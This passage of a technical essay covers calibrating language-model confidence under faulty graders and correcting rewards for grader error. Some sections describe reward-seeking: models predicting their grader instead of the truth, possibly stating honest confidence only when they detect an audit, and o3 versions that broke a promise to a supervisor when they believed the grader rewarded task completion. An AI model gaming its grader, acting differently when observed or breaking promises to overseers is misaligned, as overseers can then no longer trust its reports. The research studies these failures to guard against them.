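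A program can delete confidence scores before a fact-checker sees the text, but deleting "may" from a sentence like "She may have been born in 1912" would change the claim. If she was born in 1913, a fact-checker could call the sentence false because the year is wrong, or acceptable because it only mentions a possibility. If fact-checkers accept such sentences, a model could raise its acceptance rate by adding "may" everywhere.

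One solution would be to have another model rewrite each sentence as a plain claim before grading, in this case "She was born in 1912". The confidence score would then clearly mean the probability that this claim is true. The rewriting model could also make mistakes, so a trainer would need to check a sample of its output.

### Rewards based on general preferences

Most chat models are also trained on human preferences. People compare pairs of responses, and a reward model learns to give the preferred response a higher score. The language model then learns to write responses that score well. The responses often have no correctness labels, and the reward model scores the whole response, including any confidence it expresses.

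In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) added a high confidence score (7 to 10) to one copy of a response and a low one (0 to 3) to another. The reward models they tested consistently rated the high-confidence copy higher, even for responses that people had rejected.

They also measured how this affects trained confidence by training Llama3-8B with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. In some runs, a quarter of the single-turn prompts included a request for the model's confidence. The table shows ECE and then AUROC for models that answered without written reasoning.

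| Test set | No confidence requested in training | Confidence requested, ordinary reward model | PPO-M | PPO-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 0.07, 0.65 | 0.10, 0.50 | 0.03, 0.61 | 0.03, 0.59 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.17, 0.58 | 0.22, 0.51 | 0.12, 0.56 | 0.05, 0.58 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.43, 0.54 | 0.55, 0.52 | 0.40, 0.58 | 0.35, 0.49 |
| GSM8K | 0.88, 0.50 | 0.90, 0.50 | 0.84, 0.57 | 0.80, 0.53 |

The second column of results is the closest available test of a grader that sees the confidence. On all six of the study's test sets, this model's accuracy and ECE add up to between 0.99 and 1.00, as expected of a model that claims near certainty every time. This reward doesn't penalise wrong confidence, so even a mild preference for high numbers in the grader can push the model to the top of the scale.

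#### Two remedies

PPO-M changes the reward model. Leng and colleagues fine-tune it on responses with random confidence scores, so that it prefers high confidence on responses that people chose and low confidence on those that people rejected. PPO-C leaves the reward model alone and removes the confidence before grading. If r is the resulting score, m a running average of past scores and q the confidence rescaled to between 0 and 1, the model receives

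r + 2(r − m)(q − 0.5).

High confidence thus raises the reward of an above-average response and lowers that of a below-average one. Neither method needs correctness labels.

Both remedies lowered ECE on all six test sets compared with the run without a confidence request. But AUROC rose in only 7 of the 12 comparisons and stayed low throughout, so the models mostly learned to state lower confidence rather than to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. On GSM8K, where the model answered only about one question in nine correctly without written reasoning, an ECE of 0.8 still means extreme overconfidence.

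The gains may have been limited because neither PPO-C nor PPO-M uses a proper scoring rule, though both rewards can correct the direction of the bias. The PPO-C reward is linear in the stated confidence q, so the best confidence is 1 for any response that scores above average and 0 for any that scores below. PPO-M also favors extreme confidence. If people chose responses of some type 60% of the time, its loss is lowest when the reward model scores high confidence above low confidence by log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. The language model then gets more reward by always claiming high confidence for this type, although 0.6 would be honest.

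Bani-Harouni and colleagues later compared both methods with their own on TriviaQA. PPO-M had an ECE of 0.326 and an AUROC of 0.527, and PPO-C had 0.361 and 0.544. Their own method reached 0.023 and 0.859, but it had the advantage of training on TriviaQA's correctness labels.

Leng and colleagues got better results when they added the PPO-M loss to Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model. For Mistral-7B on CommonsenseQA, ECE fell from 0.18 to 0.05 and AUROC rose from 0.57 to 0.62. Further DPO on the same data without the confidence terms lowered ECE only to 0.12, so the extra data accounts for part of the improvement in calibration.

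#### Reward models in 2026

More recent reward models still have this bias. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including the top model on a major benchmark, by adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before an answer. All five scored a wrong answer higher without the hedge than a wrong answer with it. When the hedge was added to the correct answer, their accuracy at picking it over a wrong one fell by 22.6% on average.

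They then tried to remove the bias from the reward models. They averaged each model's internal activations over hedged answers and over plain ones, took the difference as the direction that represents hedging, and subtracted the component along that direction before the model computed its score. This reduced the penalty on hedging in all five models. Afterwards, the models scored answers roughly as a good grader should, giving higher scores to plain wording when they had ranked the answers correctly and to hedged wording when they had not.

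Numerical or graded confidence was harder to correct. Fein and colleagues attached "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to answers and measured whether the level a reward model preferred correlated with the answer being correct. Removing the confidence directions raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for one Qwen-based model. For a Llama-based model, it lowered the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13, because the model's preference for high confidence already contained useful information.

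*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) traces the penalty on doubt to the human preference data. It cites evidence that raters in such datasets mark down expressions of uncertainty and miss more factual errors in assertive text. This is consistent with the EMBER result, because people there had a reference answer to compare against. Without one, a rater may have little besides the response's tone to go on.

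Retraining on the same kind of preferences would therefore probably bring the bias back. Correcting a different bias could also strengthen this one. *Reward Bias Substitution* notes that models may write longer responses when they are unsure, because they hedge more, so a length penalty could also penalize honest expressions of doubt.

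## Whether a model trained on a faulty grader still tracks the truth

The awkwardly formatted answer from the earlier example has a 0.95 chance of being right, but a fully trained model gives it a confidence of 0.57. Training may have lowered the model's internal estimate that the answer is right. Or the model may still represent the 0.95 internally and have learned that the grader often rejects this format, in which case a better method might recover the 0.95. The reward formulas don't determine which of these happened, because they make s the best confidence to state however the model computes it.

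### Reporting the truth and predicting the evaluator

Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described the general problem in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a 2021 report from the Alignment Research Center. They imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the vault's cameras will show. A second component, the reporter, answers questions about the vault by reading the AI's internal state. People train the reporter on cases where they can judge from the camera images what happened.

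Two different reporters would do equally well in this training. One translates the AI's own information into an answer, while the other predicts what a person would conclude from the images and gives that as its answer. They disagree only when the images are misleading. If a thief takes the diamond and leaves a photograph of it in front of the camera, the first reporter answers that the diamond is gone and the second that it is still there.

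More labels from the same evaluator would not help. An evaluator who always gives the same verdict on the same evidence is fully predictable, so a reporter that predicts the evaluator matches every label, including the wrong ones. A truthful reporter loses reward each time the evaluator is wrong, so it can at best tie with the reporter that predicts the evaluator. Christiano and colleagues therefore looked for other ways to favour the truthful reporter, such as penalising complicated reporters, and found cases in which this could fail.

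In confidence training, a grader evaluates the model's answer, and the model can report either how likely the answer is to be right or how likely the grader is to accept it. Graders also make random errors, which no model can predict, and these errors change how the two probabilities compare.

### How much reward there is in predicting the grader

Suppose a model has already written its answers, and each has a true probability p = 0.9 of being correct. Half of the answers include a unit. The grader never accepts a wrong answer. It accepts 95% of correct answers without a unit and 55% of correct answers with one, so the acceptance probability s is 0.855 without a unit and 0.495 with one. The table compares three ways of stating confidence.

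| What the model states | Without a unit | With a unit | Expected Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true probability | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.270 |
| One lowered confidence for all answers | 0.675 | 0.675 | 0.219 |
| The acceptance probability | 0.855 | 0.495 | 0.187 |

Lowering every confidence to 0.675 reduces the Brier loss by 0.051 and only requires the model to know how strict the grader is on average. Taking the units into account reduces the loss by a further 0.032, which is the variance of s among answers with the same p. This equality holds in general under the Brier score, so a model that bases its confidence on p alone can improve its reward by predicting the grader only to the extent that s varies among answers equally likely to be right.

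When grader errors are random, s doesn't vary among such answers, so a model can earn the highest possible reward by following the truth and shifting its confidences by a fixed rule. When errors follow a rare pattern, learning the pattern adds little reward. If only 2% of the answers included a unit, predicting the grader would raise the reward by 0.0025, and a short training run could easily miss that gain because rewards vary far more from one answer to the next.

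### The case that the model keeps to the truth

When a grader is usually right, its labels mostly follow correctness, which a model can learn as a single pattern across arithmetic, history and chemistry. A pretrained model already contains much information about which statements are true, so training may only need to connect that information to the stated confidence. The grader's systematic mistakes are each tied to some format or topic, so learning them takes more examples and improves the training score less. Random errors have no pattern to learn, and over many answers they average out to a fixed shift in confidence.

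To predict whether the grader will accept an answer, a model may also need to estimate whether the answer is correct. Whether an exact-match rule accepts "Canberra" depends on both whether Canberra is the right answer and how the reference spells it. A model that states s, the probability that the grader accepts its answer, could therefore still compute p, the probability that the answer is correct, as an intermediate step.

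#### Knowledge behind wrong answers

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, looked for information about the correct answer in models that they had trained to sometimes answer wrongly. They fine-tuned eight open models separately on 12 sets of two-choice questions, producing 96 models. The training labels were correct when the prompt contained the name "Alice" but followed a consistent, wrong rule when it contained "Bob". In the addition problems, for example, Bob's labels counted a sum as true if its first digit was one too high.

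The researchers then trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations (its internal numerical values) at a single layer. They trained the probes on Alice prompts and tested them on Bob prompts, where the models had learned to give Bob's answers. They compared the results with an upper benchmark from probes trained with correct labels on Alice prompts and a lower benchmark from probes trained with Bob's labels on Bob prompts. The best type of probe recovered 89% of the difference in AUROC between the benchmarks. When trained only on the easiest quarter of the Alice questions and tested on the hardest quarter of the Bob questions, it recovered 75%, with an AUROC of 0.79 between benchmarks of 0.53 and 0.87.

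The models followed Bob's rule but still contained usable information about the correct answer. On Alice prompts, the model's output matches the truth, so a probe trained on them could have learned to detect either one. Probes on the middle layers mostly followed the truth, while some on later layers followed the output. These models were trained to give yes-or-no answers rather than confidence levels, but the result makes it plausible that a model could state 0.57 and still contain the information that would support 0.95.

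#### What the probes had that a confidence reward lacks

Those probes were trained on correct labels, but in confidence training the faulty grader supplies all the labels. Another experiment by Mallen and colleagues is closer to that case. They trained probes with Bob's labels on Bob prompts and tested them on Alice prompts, where the models answered truthfully. The probes did not switch to the truthful output, which suggests that they had learned Bob's rule itself. So the correct answer may be easy to read from the activations, but a probe will find it only if it is trained on labels that match it.

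Methods that need few or no labels still depended on someone choosing examples on which the model was truthful. Mallen and colleagues tried two that search the activations for a pattern in which a statement and its negation get opposite values. Both recovered 54% of the difference on hard Bob questions when they used only easy Alice questions, but the figures fell to 15% and 36% when they used all the prompts.

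Alice's labels also helped the models keep the truth separate from Bob's rule, and a model trained with a single faulty grader lacks that help. The fine-tuning was also light, adjusting only a small set of added parameters. In runs that changed all the parameters, the best probe recovered 69% on the hard Bob questions, compared with 76% for the same models under light fine-tuning. A long reinforcement-learning run could disturb the original knowledge more, although nothing in these experiments shows that it would erase that knowledge.

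A detector that flags suspicious cases may not need examples of them. Mallen and colleagues fitted one to the pattern of probe outputs on easy Alice questions, without showing it any Bob prompts. It separated hard Bob questions from hard Alice questions with an average AUROC of up to 0.95. Such a detector could flag that a model is answering in an unusual way, but it could not estimate how likely the answer is to be right.

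#### Students that outperform their supervisors

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI trained strong student models on labels from weaker supervisor models. The students copied some of their supervisors' errors but were consistently more accurate than the supervisors. When trained with an additional loss term on labels from a model of roughly GPT-2's ability, GPT-4 came close to GPT-3.5's performance on language tasks. Larger students also agreed with the supervisor's errors less often than smaller ones, although they had more capacity to fit them.

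That is good evidence about accuracy but much weaker evidence about confidence. If a supervisor mislabels 30% of yes-or-no questions at random, a student capable of answering every question correctly can still do so, while its confidence settles at 0.7. The additional loss term doesn't solve this, because it rewarded confidence in the student's own predictions even where they differed from the supervisor's labels. That pushes probabilities towards 0 and 1 whether or not such confidence is justified.

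Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur proved in 2024 when such a student must improve on its supervisor. Translated to the Brier score, with E for the average over all answers, their result is

E(q − p)² ≤ E(s − p)² − E(q − s)².

The left side is the student's distance from the truth, and the right side is the grader's distance from the truth minus the student's mismatch with the grader. The inequality assumes that the model can learn the confidence function p, and that the average of any two confidence functions it can learn is also one it can learn.

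The middle row of the table applies the formula to a model that can't respond to units. This model outputs 0.675 throughout, so its squared distance from the truth is 0.051. The grader's squared distance is 0.083, and the difference of 0.032 is the part that the model could not fit. If the model can learn about units, it matches the grader exactly, and both the formula's last term and the guaranteed improvement are zero. Mulgund and Pabbaraju extended the result in 2025 to other losses, including the cross-entropy loss on which the logarithmic score is based.

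The models' knowledge matters as well as their flexibility. Goel and colleagues (2025) found that students gain more from a weak supervisor when the student and supervisor know different things. A judge that shares most of the model's mistakes is a poor supervisor in this respect, because the model has little correct knowledge to counter those mistakes.

### The case that the model learns the grader

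A pretrained model has also learned what people commonly believe, how textbooks phrase their answers and what examiners tend to mark down, so the truth is not the only target it already represents. If an LLM judge relies on its own knowledge, a model may be able to predict the verdict from the popular answer alone. For a misconception, the popular answer could even be the simpler target, since the truth is an exception to a widespread belief. A 2021 report by Christiano and colleagues made the related point that if an AI's internal concepts differ greatly from human ones, translating them into a true answer might be harder than predicting what a person would say.

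A model can also earn some reward by learning any predictable pattern in the grader's errors. It may learn such a pattern later because the truth is simpler, but more training gives weak signals more time to add up. Egashira and colleagues' models learned several artificial patterns within 500 steps, and a commercial training run is much longer.

A model is much more likely to track the truth when the grader's errors are random, because predicting the grader then earns no extra reward. When errors are common and tied to something obvious, such as a unit or a sentence-length answer, the model will very probably learn them. It is less certain whether it will learn rare or subtle errors, and much depends on how long training lasts.

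### Learning the grader's habits without a concept of a grader

A model can fit s without representing anything like a grader. It might have learned to state lower confidence after writing a unit because higher confidence earned less reward in training. Or it might represent the process that marks its answers and base its confidence on that representation. In either case, the model could state 0.495 for the same answer.

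If the grader were replaced by one that accepts units, a model that had learned a habit of low confidence in answers with units would keep understating its confidence until further training corrected the habit. A model that reported low confidence because it expected the old grader to reject units could adjust as soon as it learned of the change.

An audit using careful human judgements on a sample of answers would expose a habit of stating low confidence in good answers with units, because the model would do the same during the audit. A model that represents its graders might instead detect the audit, state the true probabilities, and then return to predicting its usual grader. Its calibration would then be better in the audit than in ordinary use. No experiment has shown this for stated confidence, but some models do adapt their behaviour to what they predict a grader will reward.

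#### Changing what a model believes about its grader

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what that grader rewards. They measured it by changing those beliefs in four versions of OpenAI's o3, taken from different stages of one reinforcement-learning run that trained capabilities and included no safety training.

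The researchers fine-tuned two copies of each version on thousands of invented news articles, memos and papers. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewards list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in Python, and users who prefer ordinary loops. For the other copy, they described the reverse. If the first copy then writes more comprehensions than the second, the model is following the grader's preference over the users'. The documents never showed an AI following either preference, so the models had no such behaviour to imitate.

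The documents had to describe two parties with opposed preferences. In preliminary trials, they described only one party's preference, and models inferred that other parties wanted the same. A model that started to write comprehensions could therefore have been trying to please the user.

Højmark and colleagues repeated this for three choices of coding style and set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the late version of the model had a stronger tendency to side with the grader than the early version did, against all three opponents. The rise was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two. When the documents set two of the other parties against each other, the model's preference between them changed comparatively little.

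The next experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish its task. One copy of the model was given documents describing a grader that rewards finishing the task and leaders who want honesty, while the other copy's documents described the reverse.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty | Difference |
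|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version could keep its promise, and whether it did depended mostly on what it believed about the grader. A second test, which pressured the model to falsify reports, showed the same pattern. What the models wrote about graders was much less informative. On tests designed to reveal reasoning about graders, the early and late versions both mentioned graders in 30% to 32% of outputs.

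#### How far to trust the measurement

The method gave sensible results on two models that the safety organisation Redwood Research had trained to cheat on coding tests. On the choice between comprehensions and loops, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. Redwood reported that gpt-oss-120b had also picked up the cheating more strongly.

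Højmark and colleagues trained three models to please a known party, and the method worked less well on the one trained to please users, which still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four tests. They suspect that this model had learned its role poorly and that the original model already leaned towards the grader. The comparison between early and late o3 is more reliable than any single figure because the same documents went into both.

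Other evidence comes from models' internal activity. The blog version of the study, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), cites Anthropic's finding that a monitor reading Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes. Such awareness need not affect behaviour, but in Claude Fable 5, Anthropic found that steering the model away from its internal representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its training reward, so the model was evidently using that representation.

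*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the test to Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on automatically checked tasks, and did not reproduce the o3 result. The o3 run was probably much larger, which may explain the difference. Højmark and colleagues also needed many attempts to get the documents and fine-tuning right, and they warn that a negative result on a new model could come from a poor set-up. With only one training run on each side, it is too early to treat reward-seeking as a normal result of reinforcement learning.

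None of these tests measured stated confidence, but the same method would work for it. The documents for one copy of the model could say that the grader rejects answers with units but users accept them, and the documents for the other copy could say that the grader accepts them but users don't. If the copies gave different confidences for the same answer with a unit, the stated confidence would depend on beliefs about the grader. If they gave the same confidence, the model might be stating the true probability or following a fixed habit, and comparing its confidence with trusted labels could distinguish the two.

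### Why attention to the grader could spread

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe reinforcement learning as selection among responses and recover the Price equation, with which biologists describe how traits spread in a population. In its simplest form, the equation makes the change in a trait over one update proportional to the covariance between the trait and the reward. If a share x of responses has the trait and earns d more reward on average than the rest, this covariance is

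x(1 − x)d.

The trait only needs to tend to occur in responses that earn more reward, even if it doesn't cause the extra reward. The word "hitchhiking" in the title refers to this. In language models trained with GRPO, the equation's estimates closely tracked the changes that Soubki and colleagues measured.

In the example with units, the equation gives a rough estimate of how strongly training pushes a model to predict its grader. Responses that allow for units earn 0.032 more than those that state 0.675 throughout. The covariance is about 0.0003 if 1% of responses do this and about 0.008 if 50% do, so the trait would spread slowly at first and about 25 times faster once it was that common. If units occurred in only 2% of answers, the pressure would be about thirteen times weaker at every stage. If the grader's errors were purely random, the advantage d would be zero. Training would still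 favour lower confidence in general, but it would not directly push the model to learn which answers the grader rejects.

This explains a habit about units, but not a general tendency to think about graders. *Physics of RL*, which studies a mathematical toy model, suggests that variety in training favors the general tendency. A habit about units helps only on tasks that involve units, while working out what the grader accepts can help on every kind of task. If a trainer adds more kinds of task but keeps the total amount of training the same, the model practices each narrow habit less and the general strategy as much as before. In the toy model, even a very rare tendency to reason about reward comes to dominate if training is varied enough.

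Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, puts such pressures into a formal framework and tests it on several training pipelines. It aims to give researchers shared measurements for testing arguments about why a trait becomes more common. These works explain how a trait might spread, but the Olmo result shows that attention to the grader doesn't always spread.

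Using several graders in confidence training can keep a model from learning the errors of one, but the toy model's prediction suggests that this precaution is weaker when the model can tell which grader will mark an answer. If the model can't tell, its best confidence is the average acceptance probability across the graders, and opposite errors partly cancel. However, trainers often send mathematics to a checking program and trivia to a matching rule, so the question reveals the grader. Dividing the questions this way would give an advantage to a model that works out how each answer will be marked.

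## Correcting the reward for known grader error

A trainer who knows a grader's error rates can build them into the reward, so that the best confidence to state is again the true probability p and not the acceptance probability s. The method comes from work on paying human forecasters. *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum* (Liu and Chen, 2018) presents a surrogate scoring rule designed to get forecasters to report honest probabilities even when the only record of the outcome is unreliable. The rule scores each forecast against both possible outcomes and combines the two scores.

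Let S₁ be the score that a stated confidence q would earn with the label 1, and S₀ the score it would earn with the label 0. The surrogate score is

[(1 − ρ+)S₁ − ρ−S₀]/J if the grader accepts the answer,

[(1 − ρ−)S₀ − ρ+S₁]/J if the grader rejects it.

On average, this equals the score under a perfect grader. The grader accepts a correct answer with probability 1 − ρ− and a wrong one with probability ρ+, so the averages are

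correct answer: [(1 − ρ−)(1 − ρ+) − ρ−ρ+]S₁/J = S₁,

wrong answer: [(1 − ρ+)(1 − ρ−) − ρ+ρ−]S₀/J = S₀.

In each line the terms with the other score cancel, and the bracket equals J.

With ρ+ = 0.05 and ρ− = 0.15, the surrogate score is 1.1875S₁ − 0.1875S₀ for an accepted answer and 1.0625S₀ − 0.0625S₁ for a rejected one. Using the Brier penalty, the corrected penalty for a confidence of 0.9 is −0.14 (a small bonus) if the grader accepts the answer and 0.86 if it rejects it. For an answer with p = 0.9 and s = 0.77, the corrected penalty averages 0.09 at a stated confidence of 0.9 and 0.107 at 0.77. Stating 0.9 therefore lowers the average penalty by 0.017, whereas under the ordinary Brier penalty it would raise it by the same amount.

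There is a shorter way to write the rule. Any score for a 0 or 1 label equals S₀ + c(S₁ − S₀), so the correction amounts to replacing the label c with

ĉ = (c − ρ+)/J.

In the example, ĉ is 1.1875 for accepted answers and −0.0625 for rejected ones. The RLCR reward c − (q − c)² equals 2qc − q² when c is 0 or 1, so the corrected reward is 2qĉ − q². Its expected value is p² − (q − p)², the same as with a perfect grader. Clipping ĉ to the usual range from 0 to 1 would remove the correction, because it would turn 1.1875 back into 1 and −0.0625 back into 0.

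### The cost in variance

The corrected reward is right on average but noisier for individual answers. The surrogate scores for acceptance and rejection differ by (S₁ − S₀)/J, so the variance has J² in its denominator, as Liu and Chen show. The table gives the variance of the Brier penalty for an answer with p = 0.9 when the model states 0.9. The third row uses the error rates described earlier for the language-model checker on MATH-500.

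| ρ+ and ρ− | J | Variance of the penalty | Compared with a perfect grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 1 | 0.058 | 1 |
| 0.05 and 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.177 | 3 times |
| 0.336 and 0.162 | 0.50 | 0.425 | 7 times |
| 0.40 and 0.40 | 0.20 | 3.90 | 68 times |

The last column shows roughly how many times more graded answers are needed to average out the noise. This increase is manageable with a moderately good grader. When J is near 0.2, getting a better grader would probably take fewer resources than the extra training.

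The problem is worse for the logarithmic score. Its ordinary reward is never positive, but with the example rates, the corrected reward at a confidence of 0.999 is +1.29 for an accepted answer and −7.34 for a rejected one. Without the limits that *Rewarding Doubt* puts on q, both rewards could grow without bound in magnitude.

### Estimating the error rates

The usual way to estimate ρ+ and ρ− is to have people check a sample of answers that the grader has also marked. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use such a sample to correct a model's measured accuracy. Their formula, which dates from 1978, is (share accepted − ρ+)/J, the same one that converts s back into p. They recommend a pilot of about ten correct and ten wrong answers, then more labels for whichever kind of error adds more to the uncertainty.

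The number of labels needed depends on the model's true accuracy. For a judge with ρ+ = 0.3 and ρ− = 0.1 that accepts 30% of answers, Lee and colleagues need about 200 labels to get a 95% interval narrower than 0.1. This case is favourable because, at those error rates, a 30% acceptance rate corresponds to a true accuracy of zero, and the interval can't extend below zero. The same formula gives more than 600 labels for a model that gets half of its answers right.

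ρ+ is especially hard to estimate when the model is good. If the model is right 90% of the time, a random sample of 200 answers contains only about 20 wrong ones. With ρ+ = 0.05, the grader would accept about one of these, and finding none or three would not be surprising.

El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, avoided this shortage by making wrong answers. They set aside about 1,500 school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset and altered the numbers in half of the correct solutions. One of their graders, AceMath-7B-RM, accepted only 2.0% of the altered solutions and rejected 39.2% of the correct ones. But a changed number may be easier to notice than a plausible mistake, so the false positive rate on a model's own errors could well be higher.

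Errors in the assumed grader error rates carry over into the model's confidence. If the true ρ− is 0.15 but the trainer assumes 0.20, the best confidence for an answer with p = 0.9 becomes 0.96. If the trainer assumes 0.10, it becomes 0.85. Overestimating how strict the grader is therefore produces overconfidence.

Liu and Chen also show how to estimate the error rates without any trusted labels. Three graders mark the same answers, and the trainer counts how often one, two or all three accept. If the graders err independently and the trainer knows whether most answers are right or wrong, these frequencies determine the average error rates. Language-model judges do not err independently. If three judges accepted exactly the same misconceptions, they would always agree, and the method would estimate their error rates as zero.

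### Why average rates fail for systematic errors

The surrogate score is unbiased for an answer only if ρ+ and ρ− are the error rates for that kind of answer. Suppose 80% of the answers in a training set are ordinary and have the usual error rates. Half of these have p = 0.9 and half have p = 0.1. The other 20% are split equally between the misconceptions described earlier and awkwardly formatted answers. The average rates across the whole set are then ρ+ = 0.186 and ρ− = 0.195.

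| Kind of answer | True probability | Best confidence, uncorrected | Best confidence, average rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, probably right | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| Ordinary, probably wrong | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0 |
| Awkward format | 0.95 | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| Misconception | 0.10 | 0.815 | 1 |

The correction stretches the range of confidences, which helps with ordinary answers that are probably right. But the misconception already has the highest confidence, so stretching raises it to certainty. Using the misconception's own error rates would bring its confidence back to 0.1, but with J = 0.15 the variance would be about 74 times that of a perfect grader. The trainer would also have to recognise which answers are misconceptions, and could then correct the labels directly.

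A grader's error rates also differ between the models it grades. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* measured J for the judge Gemma 4 31B on biology questions and found 0.53 for answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.18 for answers from Gemma 3 12B. On mathematics, the values were close, at 0.67 and 0.64. Applying one model's rates to the other reversed a comparison of their accuracy and produced an interval that excluded the true difference.

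Borrowing Qwen's rates for Gemma 3 would also damage a confidence reward. The judge's acceptance rate for Gemma 3's biology answers implies a ρ+ of about 0.53 and a ρ− of about 0.29. An answer with p = 0.95 then has an acceptance probability of about 0.70, and correcting it with Qwen's rates gives 0.48, which is further from 0.95 than the uncorrected value. Rates measured at the start of training can go wrong in the same way, because the model changes as it trains.

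### Rescaling the finished model's confidence

A trainer can also leave the reward unchanged, let the model learn s, and adjust its stated confidence afterwards using a small set of trusted labels. One common method, Platt scaling, adjusts the confidence using a curve with two fitted parameters. For random errors, the right adjustment is the straight line p = (q − ρ+)/J, which the trainer can fit to the trusted labels without estimating the two error rates separately. If 180 of 200 trusted answers with a stated confidence near 0.77 are correct, the true probability at that confidence is 0.90, give or take 0.04.

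Rescaling is simpler than changing the reward and adds no noise to training. For random errors on fixed answers, it should work about as well. But a program has to apply the adjustment, so a user who reads the model's own text still sees 77%. Rescaling also can't change the answers, because it happens after training. If joint training has taught the model to give the misconception instead of the correct answer, rescaling can only lower the confidence reported with it.

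The trusted labels need to be accurate. Penso found that label errors affected rescaling image classifiers more than training them. A few hundred careful human labels are therefore more useful here than thousands from the training grader.

An adjustment that always maps higher confidence to higher confidence doesn't change the order of the answers, so it doesn't change the AUROC. In the mixed training set above, the best such adjustment gives a confidence of 0.10 to the ordinary answers that are probably wrong and 0.775 to all the others, including the misconceptions. ECE on the trusted labels would then be 0, because 77.5% of the answers given 0.775 are correct. But the misconceptions would still have a confidence of 0.775 when their true probability of being correct is 0.1.

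Adding information about the answer can change the order. Li (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, describes a version of Platt scaling whose shift depends on features such as the topic. A feature that identifies answers that contain units would let the trainer raise the confidence of only those answers. For misconceptions, the trainer would need a feature that identifies them, which a topic label would do only roughly.

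### Noise-corrected policy gradients

Researchers have tested reward corrections in reinforcement learning for accuracy, but not for confidence. In *Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Yet Noisy Rewards Under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and Liu (2025) derive a "backward" correction that uses both error rates to make the reward unbiased, and a "forward" correction that needs only ρ−. According to Gupta and Joshi, the trainer can estimate ρ− during training by sending about 10% of a rule-based checker's rejections to a small language model. When the planted errors were false negatives that depended on format, the forward correction raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2. With real graders, the gain over the uncorrected rule was 1.2 to 2.8 points.

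El Mansouri and colleagues replace the correctness reward with ĉ, using one pair of rates for all questions. The table shows their results with real reward models as graders and a version of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation. The first four rows are for mathematics and the last two for programming.

| Model and grader | J | Accuracy without correction | Accuracy with correction |
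|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, AceMath-7B-RM | 0.59 | 52.52% | 59.21% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Llama3.1-8B-ORM | 0.46 | 63.98% | 68.50% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, AceMath-7B-RM | 0.59 | 70.90% | 73.20% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, Llama3.1-8B-ORM | 0.46 | 72.61% | 74.88% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, RM-Mistral-7B | 0.24 | 8.55% | 8.68% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, RM-Mistral-7B | 0.24 | 9.01% | 10.50% |

The correction may produce these gains simply by enlarging the advantages. Subtracting the group average removes ρ+ and leaves every advantage multiplied by 1/J, or about 1.7 for AceMath-7B-RM. The update still favours the same responses, but the reward counts for more against the penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point. Weakening that penalty might give the same gain. The larger advantages would also explain the otherwise odd result that the corrected Llama model reached 71.04% with planted error rates of 0.1 and 0.2, compared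 with 65.69% with a perfect grader.

If the algorithm also divides by the standard deviation, the factor 1/J cancels and the correction has no effect. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore divide by an estimate of what the standard deviation would be with a perfect grader. This raised accuracy by 2.7 and 2.8 points with the two mathematics graders. They also tried the correction while dividing by the ordinary standard deviation, which by their own argument should have matched uncorrected training. Accuracy was instead 3.7 points lower with one grader and 0.8 points higher with the other, so differences of two or three points may be due to chance.

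#### What a confidence reward needs

In confidence training, the correction has to change which confidence has the highest expected reward, whereas in accuracy training it only has to restore the size of the update. The trainer must therefore use ĉ in the score itself, as in 2qĉ − q², before computing advantages. If the trainer instead multiplied the advantages by 1/J afterward, the confidence with the highest expected reward would still be s.

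Confidence training also requires both ρ+ and ρ−, while accuracy training can use ρ− alone. For accuracy, a trainer could give each accepted response a reward of ρ− and each rejected one a reward of −(1 − ρ−). Correct responses then earn 0 on average and wrong ones −J, so the update has the right direction whatever ρ+ is. A stated probability must also have the right size, and the correction (s − ρ+)/J depends on both rates.

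As in RLCR, the trainer should subtract the group's average reward but not divide by the standard deviation. The grader's error rates should be measured on the model's current answers and rechecked as training proceeds. Average rates, whatever their values, cannot correct for grader errors that correlate with the model's own mistakes. Correction failed on such errors even in accuracy training with the true rates.

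### Second graders for rejected answers

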